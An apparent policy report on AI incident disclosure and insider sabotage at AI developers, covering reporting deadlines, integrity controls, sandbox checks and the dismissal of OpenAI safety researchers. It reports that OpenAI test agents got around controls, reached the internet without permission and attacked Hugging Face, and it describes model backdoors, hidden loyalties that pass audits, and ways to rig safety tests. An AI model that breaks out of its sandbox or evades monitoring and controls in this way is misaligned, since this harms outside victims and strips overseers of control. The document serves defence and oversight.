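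The NTSB usually publishes a preliminary report within about 30 days of a crash, which sets out facts and doesn't name a cause. An AI developer can do something similar within days if it keeps observations apart from explanations. A first notice should give:

- what the company has observed, with times, and how it knows
- how confident it is in each statement
- the explanations it is still considering, including those that would embarrass it
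- the date of the next update, which it should keep even if it has nothing new to report

Hugging Face did most of this in its notice of 16 July. It named what the intruder had reached and said it was still checking whether customers' data was affected and did not know which model was involved, but it gave no date for an update. OpenAI labelled its findings preliminary and later added dated updates above the original text, so readers could see what had changed. But it also wrote that "all evidence suggests" the models were intent on finding a solution to the test, a very confident claim about motive two days after the first alert.

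For the invented sandbox transfer, a good first notice might read: "At 1:50 a.m. on Tuesday, one of our agents sent data to an outside server. The server's operator has confirmed receiving it. Forty minutes before the transfer, someone using a staff account changed the sandbox's configuration. We do not know whether that change was authorised, whether it was a mistake, or whether it caused the transfer. The agent may have acted without instructions. We have suspended it and will publish an update on Friday."

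The notice does not name the engineer or use the word "sabotage". If the company announced that it suspected sabotage, everyone in the office would know whom it meant, and an apology three weeks later would not undo that. The company can still tell regulators and police about its suspicion privately. It should also withhold details that only a culprit would know and technical details of any vulnerability it has not yet fixed.

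### Reporting deadlines

The law may not let a developer choose when to report. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act also requires developers to report serious incidents, and those who sign the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI use it to show that they comply with the Act.

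| Rule | First report due | Clock starts when the developer |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | discovers the incident |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | determines that an incident has occurred |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | becomes aware that its model was involved |

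If the reporting periods began on 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents with Hugging Face, the New York deadline was 23 July, the EU deadline for a cybersecurity breach was 25 July and the California deadline was 4 August. OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July came before all three, but it was a blog post, not an official report.

It is doubtful whether California's law covered the incident. Most of its definition of an incident requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's agents got around many controls, but lawyers could dispute whether they deceived OpenAI and what ExploitGym was designed to provoke.

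The AI Kill Switch Act, the shutdown bill that two members of Congress introduced after the break-in, has a wider gap. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill's reporting duty applies only to events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a structured test when they attacked. A developer could therefore avoid reporting a real intrusion by pointing out that it began as a test.

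A suspicion of sabotage does not extend any of the deadlines in the table. The rules depend on what happened and whether a model was involved, and none makes an exception for deliberate incidents. California's definition expressly includes unauthorised changes to a model's weights that lead to death or injury. The EU code's deadlines run from when a developer has reasonable grounds to suspect that its model contributed, even if it has no proof yet.

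A developer that suspects an insider should therefore report on time and list sabotage among the possible explanations. It can correct the report later, since California accepts amended reports and the EU code provides for updates at least every four weeks until the developer has resolved the incident, followed by a final report within 60 days. A developer has no incident to report if it knows that the event never took place, for example because someone forged a screenshot, but if it is not sure, it is safer to report. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that knowingly blamed an invented saboteur for a dangerous failure could break that rule.

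A developer that doesn't look for incidents will discover few of them, and this weakness in the table's starting points matters more than the number of days. In late May, some OpenAI staff saw agents using the internet without permission, but the warning did not reach the people who could have recognised its importance. A 72-hour deadline is of little use if a company takes seven weeks to recognise an incident its staff have already seen.

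### A channel between Washington and Beijing

Between 16 and 20 July, Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it but not whose they were. If the victim had been a Chinese laboratory, its engineers would have traced the attack towards American infrastructure and found AI agents more capable than most human hackers. Chinese officials might well have concluded that the US government was sabotaging a rival, as some strategists expect governments to do. They might have retaliated before OpenAI noticed that its test had gone wrong.

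On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, along with a regular dialogue on advanced AI. A government could use such a channel to say that a company in its country has lost control of some agents and is stopping them. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in a 1971 agreement, in which they promised to notify each other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation. Because the agreement covers unexplained incidents, a government should call before it knows the cause.

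A bare denial would achieve little, since a guilty government would deny responsibility too. The message needs details that the receiving government can check in its own logs, such as the addresses the agents are using and when the developer will shut them down. If the attack stops at that time, the receiving government learns that the sender controls those agents. To be sure that the attack was an accident, it would also need to see the agents' instructions and transcripts, and probably to have its own experts examine them.

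The channel could also help when a third party frames one country for an attack on the other. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained a forged clue pointing to North Korea, which security researchers took about a month to expose. A government that receives an accusation and its evidence privately can point out such a forgery before the accuser commits itself publicly.

A channel between governments works only if both sides answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. And a government can only pass on what its companies have told it. OpenAI did not know until 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so even a perfect channel could not have carried news of the attack while it was happening.

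## Controls that make insider sabotage harder to commit and easier to detect

Much of the security work at AI companies aims to stop people from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Stealing them requires moving a very large file out of the company, which the company can watch for. Sabotage doesn't require moving any files, because an engineer with permission to edit training data, a system prompt or a safety test can alter it in place with an ordinary login.

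Security specialists treat confidentiality (keeping secrets in) and integrity (preventing unauthorised changes) as separate problems. *AI Integrity*, a 2026 report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), defines the integrity of AI systems as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise their behaviour. The word "unauthorised" is awkward with insiders, because a company may have authorised someone to edit a dataset without anticipating their motive. Checking permissions won't catch that person, so somebody has to review the change itself.

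### What RAND's security levels cover

The best-known security framework for frontier developers comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND. It identifies 38 ways to attack and defines five security levels, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Each level corresponds to a stronger attacker. *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, puts amateurs at level 1, crime syndicates and insiders at level 3, and states pursuing their priority targets at level 5.

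The insiders considered at level 3 are trying to steal the model weights. Some precautions against them also make tampering harder, and a RAND guide lists physical access controls as protection against both theft and tampering. But a limit on how much data can leave a server won't stop someone from editing a file on it, and encrypting the finished weights won't repair a model already trained on poisoned documents. A developer could reach a high security level and still let one person rewrite a safety test, so a high level is weak evidence of protection against sabotage.

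RAND extended the framework in July 2026 with *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which deals with the know-how behind a model. This know-how can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The report describes 44 attack routes and proposes five further levels, but these too are about disclosure.

*AI Integrity*, another recent report, starts from tampering and calls for strict access controls, tamper-proof logs and insider-threat programmes around the machines that developers use to build models. Banerjee, an author of the report, describes "model subversion", in which someone embeds malicious behaviour that appears all the time or only under certain conditions. This method would particularly suit someone staging an incident, because the public would see the model itself misbehave.

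A developer can't count on finding such behaviour in the finished model. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) notes that people can already train models that secretly favour one person or organisation and still pass black-box audits, in which the auditor can only question the model. These were proofs of concept in open-weight models, and a developer's own auditors would have more access. But even the best tool in the *AuditBench* experiments missed many planted behaviours. Rejecting a bad edit also takes far less work than retraining a model to remove its effects.

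### Minimum access

The *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats* (2022), from the CERT Division at Carnegie Mellon University, lists 22 practices. One is to give each person only the access their work requires. That would have prevented the deletions in Beijing, but it would have done much less to stop Tian Keyu at ByteDance or Vipul Bhrigu in Michigan, because both worked alongside their victims.

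The main drawback of restricting access is the time researchers spend waiting. If 1,000 researchers each lose 20 minutes a week to access requests, the company loses about 333 hours a week, or the work of eight full-time people. Researchers who can't open a neighbouring team's files may also repeat its mistakes.

Minimum access usually fails gradually, because people collect permissions as they change projects and nobody has much reason to remove the old ones. In Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, one of three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 says that she had access to an executive's email for recruiting and that the IT department did not remove it when she asked. OpenAI disputes the researchers' account of the dismissals. A company can avoid such arguments by making every permission expire unless somebody renews it.

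Reading and changing a file should require separate permissions, because sabotage, unlike theft, involves changing something. A company worried about sabotage can therefore let many people read the training code but very few change it, which interferes with research much less than hiding the code would.

### The two-person rule

A two-person rule requires a second authorised person to approve sensitive actions, such as changing a system prompt or opening a sandbox to the internet. The rule stops a lone saboteur unless the approver misses the problem. It also catches honest mistakes, which are far more common, so it can be worthwhile even at a company that never has a saboteur.

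If a company makes 200 sensitive changes a week and a colleague takes 15 minutes to check each one, the checks take 50 hours, more than one engineer's working week. Urgent repairs are harder to accommodate. Most companies will want an emergency route that lets one person act alone at night, but a saboteur would want to use it too. A company can allow this route if every use alerts several people at once and somebody reviews the change the next morning.

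Software should block any change that lacks a second person's approval, because people can bypass a written policy. xAI had a review process in May 2025, but by its own account an employee bypassed it to change Grok's instructions. Each approval should cover one exact version, identified by its hash, so that nobody can get a harmless edit approved and then alter it. Administrators should also need a second person's approval to switch this requirement off.

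An AI agent is a poor substitute for a second human reviewer. If the engineer who made a change also controls the reviewing agent's instructions, one person has in effect approved it twice. In *I’m Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) apply personnel security methods to AI systems, which they think could become harmful insiders themselves. Agents can still help by flagging suspicious edits for a human reviewer.

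### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of tampered changes and misses 40%. If a second reviewer works independently and is equally good, that person misses 40% of what the first missed, so 16% of tampered changes get past both. A third such reviewer would reduce this to 6.4%.

Reviewers who trust the same author do worse. Suppose 20 of the 100 tampered changes come from a respected senior engineer, and both reviewers approve that engineer's work without really reading it. Each independently catches 75% of the other 80, so each still catches 60 out of 100, the same as before. But together they miss all 20 of the senior engineer's changes and 5 of the other 80 (25% of 25%), for a total of 25%. A third reviewer with the same habit would only reduce this to about 21%.

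The general formula for two equally good reviewers is

share missed by both = m² + ρm(1 − m)

where m is the share that each misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With m = 0.4, independent reviewers (ρ = 0) miss 16%. If they always miss the same changes (ρ = 1), they miss 40%, and the company is paying the second one for nothing. The example with the senior engineer has a ρ of 0.375.

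If two reviewers run the same scanner and read only what it flags, neither will see tampering that the scanner misses. A company can make them less likely to miss the same tampering by picking the second reviewer at random from another team and giving that person different tools.

Adding a second reviewer can also make both reviewers less careful, because each knows someone else is checking. If their individual catch rates fall below about 37%, the two together will miss more than one careful reviewer would alone.

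A company has to measure its reviewers' real catch rate, for instance by having an authorised team insert harmless errors and count how many the reviewers find. Small trials give imprecise estimates. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Real saboteurs may also escape detection more often than the trial suggests, since they can choose changes their colleagues are unlikely to question.

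### Separating builders from testers

A team that trains a model shouldn't also decide whether the model passes. Otherwise one person could introduce a fault and then adjust the test that would have revealed it. Separate testers also offer some protection against invented results. If Tian did pass off a public model as his own project's result, as his former colleagues allege, a tester could have discovered this quickly by comparing the model's files with the project's training records.

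Testers who didn't build a system take longer to understand it and may miss faults that its builders would look for first. The builders can explain the system and suggest tests, as airline engineers do in crash investigations, as long as they can't choose which results count.

Separating the testers from the builders gives less protection than it appears to if the testers depend on the builders' software, or if one manager with a launch date to meet is in charge of both teams. In either case, the company doesn't have two independent checks.

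### Signed code and recorded provenance

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a software industry standard for recording where a program came from. It began at Google, and the Open Source Security Foundation now maintains it. At its first build level, a program comes with a record of how it was built. At the second, a hosted build service creates and signs the record, so an engineer can't simply type one in. At the third, the service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key out of reach of the people who run the builds.

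An AI developer can apply the same idea to a model by recording the hashes of the training data, code and settings alongside the hash of the resulting weights. If someone later swaps the weights, their hash won't match the recorded one. Each machine can also compare its software with a signed copy before a run, and stop if the two differ. At ByteDance, according to Tian's former colleagues, the team searched for months before somebody noticed strange edits to standard training software on one machine. This check could have caught that kind of edit at the start of the next run.

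A strict system would be less convenient for researchers, who like to change a line and rerun the program immediately, because each change would have to go through the build service first. A developer could exempt small experiments and apply the full rules to any run that might produce a released model.

A signature can't show that a file was safe when it was signed. *AI Integrity* reports that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted malicious text in public code repositories, which gave DeepSeek's R1 model a backdoor. A perfect provenance record would have included the poisoned text and marked it as genuine. Investigators could still have used the record afterwards to find every model trained on the same repositories.

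SLSA's build levels have the same limit with insiders, since the build service will sign a program even if it contains a saboteur's code. The highest level of SLSA's separate track for source code requires two people to review each change.

### Repeat runs by a second team

A second team can repeat an experiment on its own machines, using a clean copy of the code. This exposes invented results and tampering that affected only the original machines. But if both teams use the same poisoned data, they will get the same wrong answer.

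A company can check for sabotage by having a second team repeat a random sample of test runs. This is much cheaper than repeating a whole frontier training run, which nobody will do just to check for sabotage. If the second team repeats 10% of test runs, someone who falsified one run has a 90% chance that it won't be repeated. Someone who falsified 20 runs has only about a 12% chance (0.9^20) that none will be repeated. Random repeats therefore work best against people who falsify many runs. The company should choose which runs to repeat only after the first team has submitted its results, so that nobody can tell in advance which runs will be checked.

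A difference between the two results is worth investigating, but it isn't yet grounds to suspect anyone, because model outputs vary from run to run.

### Monitoring unusual access

The CERT guide recommends establishing the normal behaviour of staff and networks before looking for departures from it. In the invented example, an alert when the engineer's account logged in from an unfamiliar laptop might have stopped the change to the sandbox.

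False alarms are the main difficulty in monitoring staff for sabotage. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff and its monitoring system wrongly flags one person in 1,000 each working day. That makes five false alarms a day, or about 1,250 a year. If the system also flags one real saboteur once that year, the chance that any given alert is correct is less than one in 1,000. The company should use alerts to decide what to check, never as proof of sabotage.

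Monitoring people also misses insiders like Bhrigu, whose normal work gives them the opportunity for sabotage. In a case like his, it works better to monitor whatever might be tampered with.

Staff who feel watched may stop reporting their own mistakes, and the company would then lose more information than it gains from monitoring. The people who run the monitoring system also need monitoring, because they can see more than almost anyone else.

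### A safety team's own tests

All of this applies to a safety team as much as to the engineers it checks. Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 dangerous tasks and will add safeguards if it completes at least 20% of them. The model completes 23. Someone who wants to avoid the safeguards could raise the threshold to 25%, or quietly drop five of the tasks the model completed, leaving 18 out of 95 (about 19%). Someone who wants to discredit the project could make a safe model look dangerous by lowering the threshold or adding an instruction that prompts the bad behaviour.

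| What someone could change | Who should control it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and instructions | The test's owner, with approval from someone on another team | The hash of the version that ran matches the approved one |
| Threshold | A group that includes people outside the project | An outside party received a dated copy before the run |
| Scores | The testing team, but not the model's builders | A second team rescores a random sample of the original transcripts |
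| Published result | The author, with approval from someone who worked on the test | The figures match the signed results, and the text lists any tasks that the team dropped |

A team will sometimes have a good reason to change a threshold or remove a faulty task after a run. It can publish the result under both the old and the new rules, with the reason for the change.

An outside evaluator's environment needs a check before the run starts. Irregular, which helped to write RAND's framework, was also the contractor that mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet in 2026. A suitable check would have caught this without anybody having to suspect sabotage:

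1. From inside the sandbox, try to reach several outside servers that the evaluator controls. Every attempt should fail unless the test plan allows it.
2. Replace any invented web addresses with ones ending in ".test" or ".invalid", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them.
3. Compare the instructions with the environment. If they tell the model that it has no internet access, that has to be true.
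4. Trigger the emergency stop and confirm that the run actually ends.
5. Record the hash of the whole configuration, lock it, and have someone from the developer and someone from the evaluator sign the record.

The software should compare the configuration with that hash throughout the run and stop the run if they differ, because someone could change a setting after the inspection. In the invented example, this would have stopped the run forty minutes before the transfer. The check can still fail if both inspectors copied their list of outside servers from a shared template, because they would miss the same things, as two reviewers using one scanner do.

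### The recording device at OpenAI

There is little public evidence about how well these controls catch saboteurs at AI companies. The most detailed recent case of insider detection involves alleged eavesdropping. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, of hiding a recorder behind a television in a San Francisco conference room.

An OpenAI team that looks for surveillance equipment found the device on 30 September 2026. Scripps News' *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding a ‘sophisticated recording device’* (2026) reports that it had been there for about two days and describes the search as a regular sweep. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026), whose headline asserts more than any court has found, quotes prosecutors as saying that Alfozan's computer held recordings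 of dozens of OpenAI meetings or conversations from throughout September. If the prosecutors are right, the sweep found this device quickly, but recording had already gone undetected for weeks.

The room had no camera when somebody installed the device. According to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026), footage from elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times in September, although he was not authorised to use it. OpenAI then added a camera inside the room, which the FBI says filmed him entering and checking behind the television. The Michigan police also got their best evidence from a camera they installed after they knew where to look.

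Alfozan had also asked an internal productivity tool about meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars, according to the criminal complaint. These searches helped investigators afterwards, but no public evidence suggests that they triggered an alert at the time. Employees look for meeting rooms every day, so flagging every such search would be useless. Searches about executives' meetings, combined with repeated visits to a room he could not book, would have been a better signal.

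Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited Alfozan's access gradually before suspending it, and coordinated his dismissal with the FBI. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, nine days after the discovery. Removing all his access at once might have warned him and led him to destroy evidence. Such a delay would be more dangerous with a suspected saboteur, who could do more damage each day they kept their access. A company could first route all of the suspect's changes through an extra reviewer, which would limit the risk without revealing much.

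OpenAI credited its AI models with helping to identify Alfozan. In Cybernews' *OpenAI claims its AI busted a spying employee*, the security adviser Adam Pilton, who had no inside knowledge of the inquiry, suspected that people had done the main work. He also warned that the company could have destroyed fingerprints or DNA by mishandling the device. The evidence in the complaint doesn't depend on trusting an AI model's conclusion, because it consists largely of camera footage, searches, chatbot prompts and a second recorder found in a bag with Alfozan's identification.

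Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting private conversations, and his trial will begin on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). The court held him as a flight risk until 24 November, when Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond. The judge said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now" (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case*). The charge and any foreign link remain unproven, and nobody has accused him of sabotage.

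The sweep found the recorder because a device wrapped in toilet paper was obviously out of place behind a television. Tampered data may be harder to spot because it can look like all the other data. The nearest equivalent to a room sweep is to regularly compare the company's running software, settings and tests with their approved versions.

### Broad access at OpenAI

Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that staff had complained about its security for years. In the article, which The Indian Express carried in November 2026, they said most of the company's code was in one shared repository, so anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size once made it hard to search, but AI agents can now search it quickly.

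Three of the sources complained that employees often modified internal tools, including the sandboxes for testing new models, and that OpenAI did not always test the changes for security problems. They were worried about attacks from outside, but an insider could also have hidden sabotage among the untested changes.

OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and does not store model weights in the shared one. It said it now reviews its internal tools regularly. This answers the complaint about current controls but doesn't contradict what the staff said about past ones. The sources are anonymous and the company has an interest in reassuring investors, so outsiders can't tell how lax the controls were. Some outside evidence comes from the security firm Hacktron AI, which says its researchers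 broke into employees' ChatGPT accounts in July and reached the shared repository. OpenAI thanked them for their findings.

OpenAI has since put more effort into security. One source told Reuters that an executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August. In early November the company announced a "security sprint" with the start-up Cathedral Systems and more than quadrupled its rewards for reports of critical flaws, according to an OpenAI post reproduced in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026). These rewards are good for finding flaws that an outsider could exploit, but they do little about an employee who misuses access that works as intended. The regular reviews of internal tools are more relevant to that risk.

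### Whether tighter access slows the work

Sabotage delays work, and a routine software check might have saved the ByteDance team months of debugging. Many controls probably slow work down too, as Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, suggested when describing the companies' priorities. He wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense.

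The argument is stronger when applied to limits on reading code. Researchers get ideas from each other's work, and a colleague who can read the code may notice a strange edit that its official reviewer missed. Hiding code from most of the staff protects secrets but leaves fewer people to spot tampering. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* that researchers see the recorder case as a reason to tighten employees' access to sensitive information.

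A developer can meet much of both demands. It should strictly control any change that could affect a released model or a safety result, since this takes only a few minutes per change and hides no information. It should restrict read access only where a leak would do serious harm, as with weights and the most valuable research.

Outside safety work makes it harder to decide who should have access. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems, but excluded some categories, including model architectures, because of the high risk of leaks. That compromise is reasonable for most tests, but a model's architecture can affect how much of its reasoning humans can read, so a safety evaluator might need to see it. Anthropic could let one or two named evaluators read those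 designs on its own machines, without permission to copy or change them.

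## Protecting whistleblowers and wrongly accused staff

Safety researchers do many things that look suspicious to someone hunting for a saboteur. They save alarming transcripts, argue with managers, talk to people outside the company and look for ways to make models fail. A company that treats these habits as warning signs will mostly investigate its own safety team.

Suppose a developer has 200 safety staff, one of whom leaks secrets. Suppose also that 90% of leakers and 60% of innocent safety staff discuss work with outside researchers on an encrypted app. About 120 of the staff then use the app this way, and each of them has a less than 1% chance of being the leaker. If the company punishes an innocent person on this evidence, other staff may stop reporting what they find.

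### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. It accused them of mishandling sensitive information, not of sabotage.

Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR's outside investigation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. She had signed an open letter in July calling for slower AI development.

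Balesni was trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models that hide their written reasoning. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss this with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outside researchers who examined the Hugging Face records, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal he shared.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. A Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times reports that security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

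The three describe different reasons:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, and his use of "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave him no details |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
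| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had asked the IT department to remove her access, opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

Financial Express adds that Wang attributes the mistake to her phone's mail app, which she says mixed the executive's inbox with her own. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they also deny being The Information's source. Greenblatt denies it too.

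OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Its 9 October statement, reproduced in The Indian Express (2026), claims "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", referring to the letter the researchers had published. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company adds that each of them broke its rules more than once and that the problem went beyond work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's email access itself.

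OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. The researchers say they never got a written explanation. Their account also rests largely on their word. A copy of Balesni's permission to speak to Greenblatt, or of Wang's requests to the IT department, would support it, but neither seems to be public.

Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, thinks the stated reasons were probably a pretext, because they were weak and differed for each person (Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*). The differences are weak evidence of that, since a leak inquiry that searches several people's messages may well find several kinds of violation. Simultaneous meetings are also an obvious way to stop one employee from warning another. The lack of written reasons is more troubling. A company may have good reason to keep an employment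 matter private, but that doesn't explain withholding the details from the employees themselves. The company's lawyers may have wanted to limit what was in writing in case of a lawsuit.

The researchers' use of disappearing messages is weak evidence of wrongdoing. Korbak says people across Silicon Valley regard them as basic security practice, and if he is right, many innocent researchers use them. But because the messages disappeared, the researchers cannot show exactly what they sent. An approved channel that keeps records would have protected both the researchers and the company.

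It remains disputed whether the researchers mishandled information, and whether OpenAI dismissed them for their safety work. Both could be partly true, since a company can find a real violation by someone it already wanted to dismiss. It would help to know how OpenAI has treated less outspoken employees who broke the same rules.

### After the dismissals

In their letter of 8 October, the researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor models, and protect open discussion with outside safety researchers. They also wanted clear rules for such contact, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, pointed out that the company would have said this whether or not it meant it. Setting clear rules would be better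 evidence that OpenAI agrees.

On 29 October twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why this was grounds for dismissal, and requested answers by 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). No reply seems to be public. Citing the New York Times, the lawmakers also wrote that months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of new models, and the executives had replied that the tests needed to move fast. If that is right, staff had good reason to want someone outside the company to hear their concerns.

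The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. But on 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other assessors, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they are short pilots without access to Slack, the company's internal messaging system. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

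Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff may discuss confidential matters only with authorised employees and must keep a record of formal conversations. This partly meets the researchers' request, because an authorised employee knows she may speak. But an employee may not get authorisation if her managers dislike her concern.

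In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI was not giving his team the access it had promised. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the company's offer and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither man publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused.

### Martin Tripp and Tesla

In June 2018 Elon Musk told Tesla's staff that an employee had committed "extensive and damaging sabotage" after failing to get a promotion. He said the man had changed the company's manufacturing software under false usernames and sent confidential data to outsiders. The employee was Martin Tripp, a technician at Tesla's battery factory in Nevada.

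Tripp called himself a whistleblower. He had given a reporter internal data on the factory's waste, and he claimed that Tesla was putting damaged batteries in cars, which Tesla denied. Input called the word "hacking" an exaggeration, since Tripp already had access to the data through his job. Tesla also passed on a tip that he was planning to attack the factory with a gun. The local sheriff investigated and found no credible threat.

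Tesla sued Tripp, and he countersued for defamation. A federal judge rejected his claim in September 2020. The two sides settled the rest of the case. Tripp agreed to pay Tesla $400,000 and admitted that his disclosures to the reporter had broken trade-secret and computer-crime laws.

The leak is proven because both sides agree that it happened. The settlement did not establish that Tripp had altered any software, and no court appears to have found that he did. A judge can reject a defamation claim without deciding that the damaging statement was true. The courts also didn't decide whether his claims about the batteries were true. Someone who hears only that Tesla won could easily conclude that the company had proved sabotage.

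### A fair investigation

In the invented sandbox case, the estimated probability of sabotage after the first clue was about 17%, which included sabotage by other people using the engineer's account. If the company dismissed the engineer in 100 such cases, at least 83 of those dismissed would be innocent.

The company should give an accused employee a specific allegation in writing. "Breach of trust" is too vague for her to answer. If the allegation reads, "At 1:10 a.m. on Tuesday, you opened the sandbox to the internet without approval, intending data to leave," she can admit making the change and deny the rest, or show that someone else made it. A written allegation also makes it harder for managers to switch to a new accusation when the original one fails.

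Investigators should preserve the evidence before they tell the accused employee about the allegation, in case she is guilty and tries to destroy it. They must keep evidence that might clear her as carefully as evidence against her. They should be more restrained in searching a personal phone, since it may contain family matters, legal advice or messages to a regulator. An outside examiner could look only at the conversations and dates that the allegation covers and pass on only what is relevant. If she refuses the search, that is weak evidence of guilt, because innocent people also have private messages.

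The investigator should be outside the employee's reporting line and shouldn't answer to anyone whose decisions the employee has criticised. At OpenAI, a central security team questioned the three researchers, which is better than leaving the job to their own managers. But it is not publicly known how much those managers influenced the outcome.

The engineer needs a chance to see the evidence, name witnesses and suggest records to check before anyone reaches a decision. A guilty person could invent a story to fit the evidence, but investigators can reduce that risk by taking the engineer's first account before showing her the logs. They can also withhold the name of a confidential source. They shouldn't base their decision on evidence she never had a chance to answer.

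The company can limit her access in the meantime, in proportion to the risk. A 17% chance of sabotage justifies requiring a colleague to approve her changes, or suspending her permission to edit sandboxes, but not removing her from the building in front of her team. She should keep her pay and her access to the channel for safety reports. Each restriction should expire after a week or two unless the investigator gives a reason to renew it.

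Someone with no stake in the project should then review the decision and have the power to overturn it and correct what the company has told her colleagues. An employment arbitrator could do this under a confidentiality agreement.

All this takes time, and the company may need to act within minutes. It can cut off an account immediately if someone seems to be using it to cause harm, and deliver the written allegation a few days later. The police may also ask the company to delay telling a suspect. The company should still record the allegation on the day it acts, so that it can't change its reasons later.

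### Catching someone who framed a colleague

This procedure also makes it harder for a saboteur to frame a colleague, as Tesla says an employee tried to do at its Fremont factory. A saboteur who frames someone wants the inquiry to end with that person. If the company dismisses the accused engineer on the first day, the saboteur keeps his access and the company loses a valuable witness. She knows which laptops she owns, how she names her files and when she normally works, so she may spot within minutes a mistake in the planted evidence that an investigator who has never met her might miss.

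The company can also learn from its limits on access, if it applies them carefully. If it restricts only the engineer and the tampering continues, someone else is probably responsible. If the tampering stops, that is little evidence against her, because a framer would also have good reason to stop. Quietly adding extra reviews for everyone who could have made the original change is better, because it may catch a framer's next attempt.

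Investigators should note who first suggested the engineer's name and what that person knew at the time. But they shouldn't treat everyone who raises a suspicion as someone who may be framing a colleague, because most will be honest even when they are wrong.

### What the law protects

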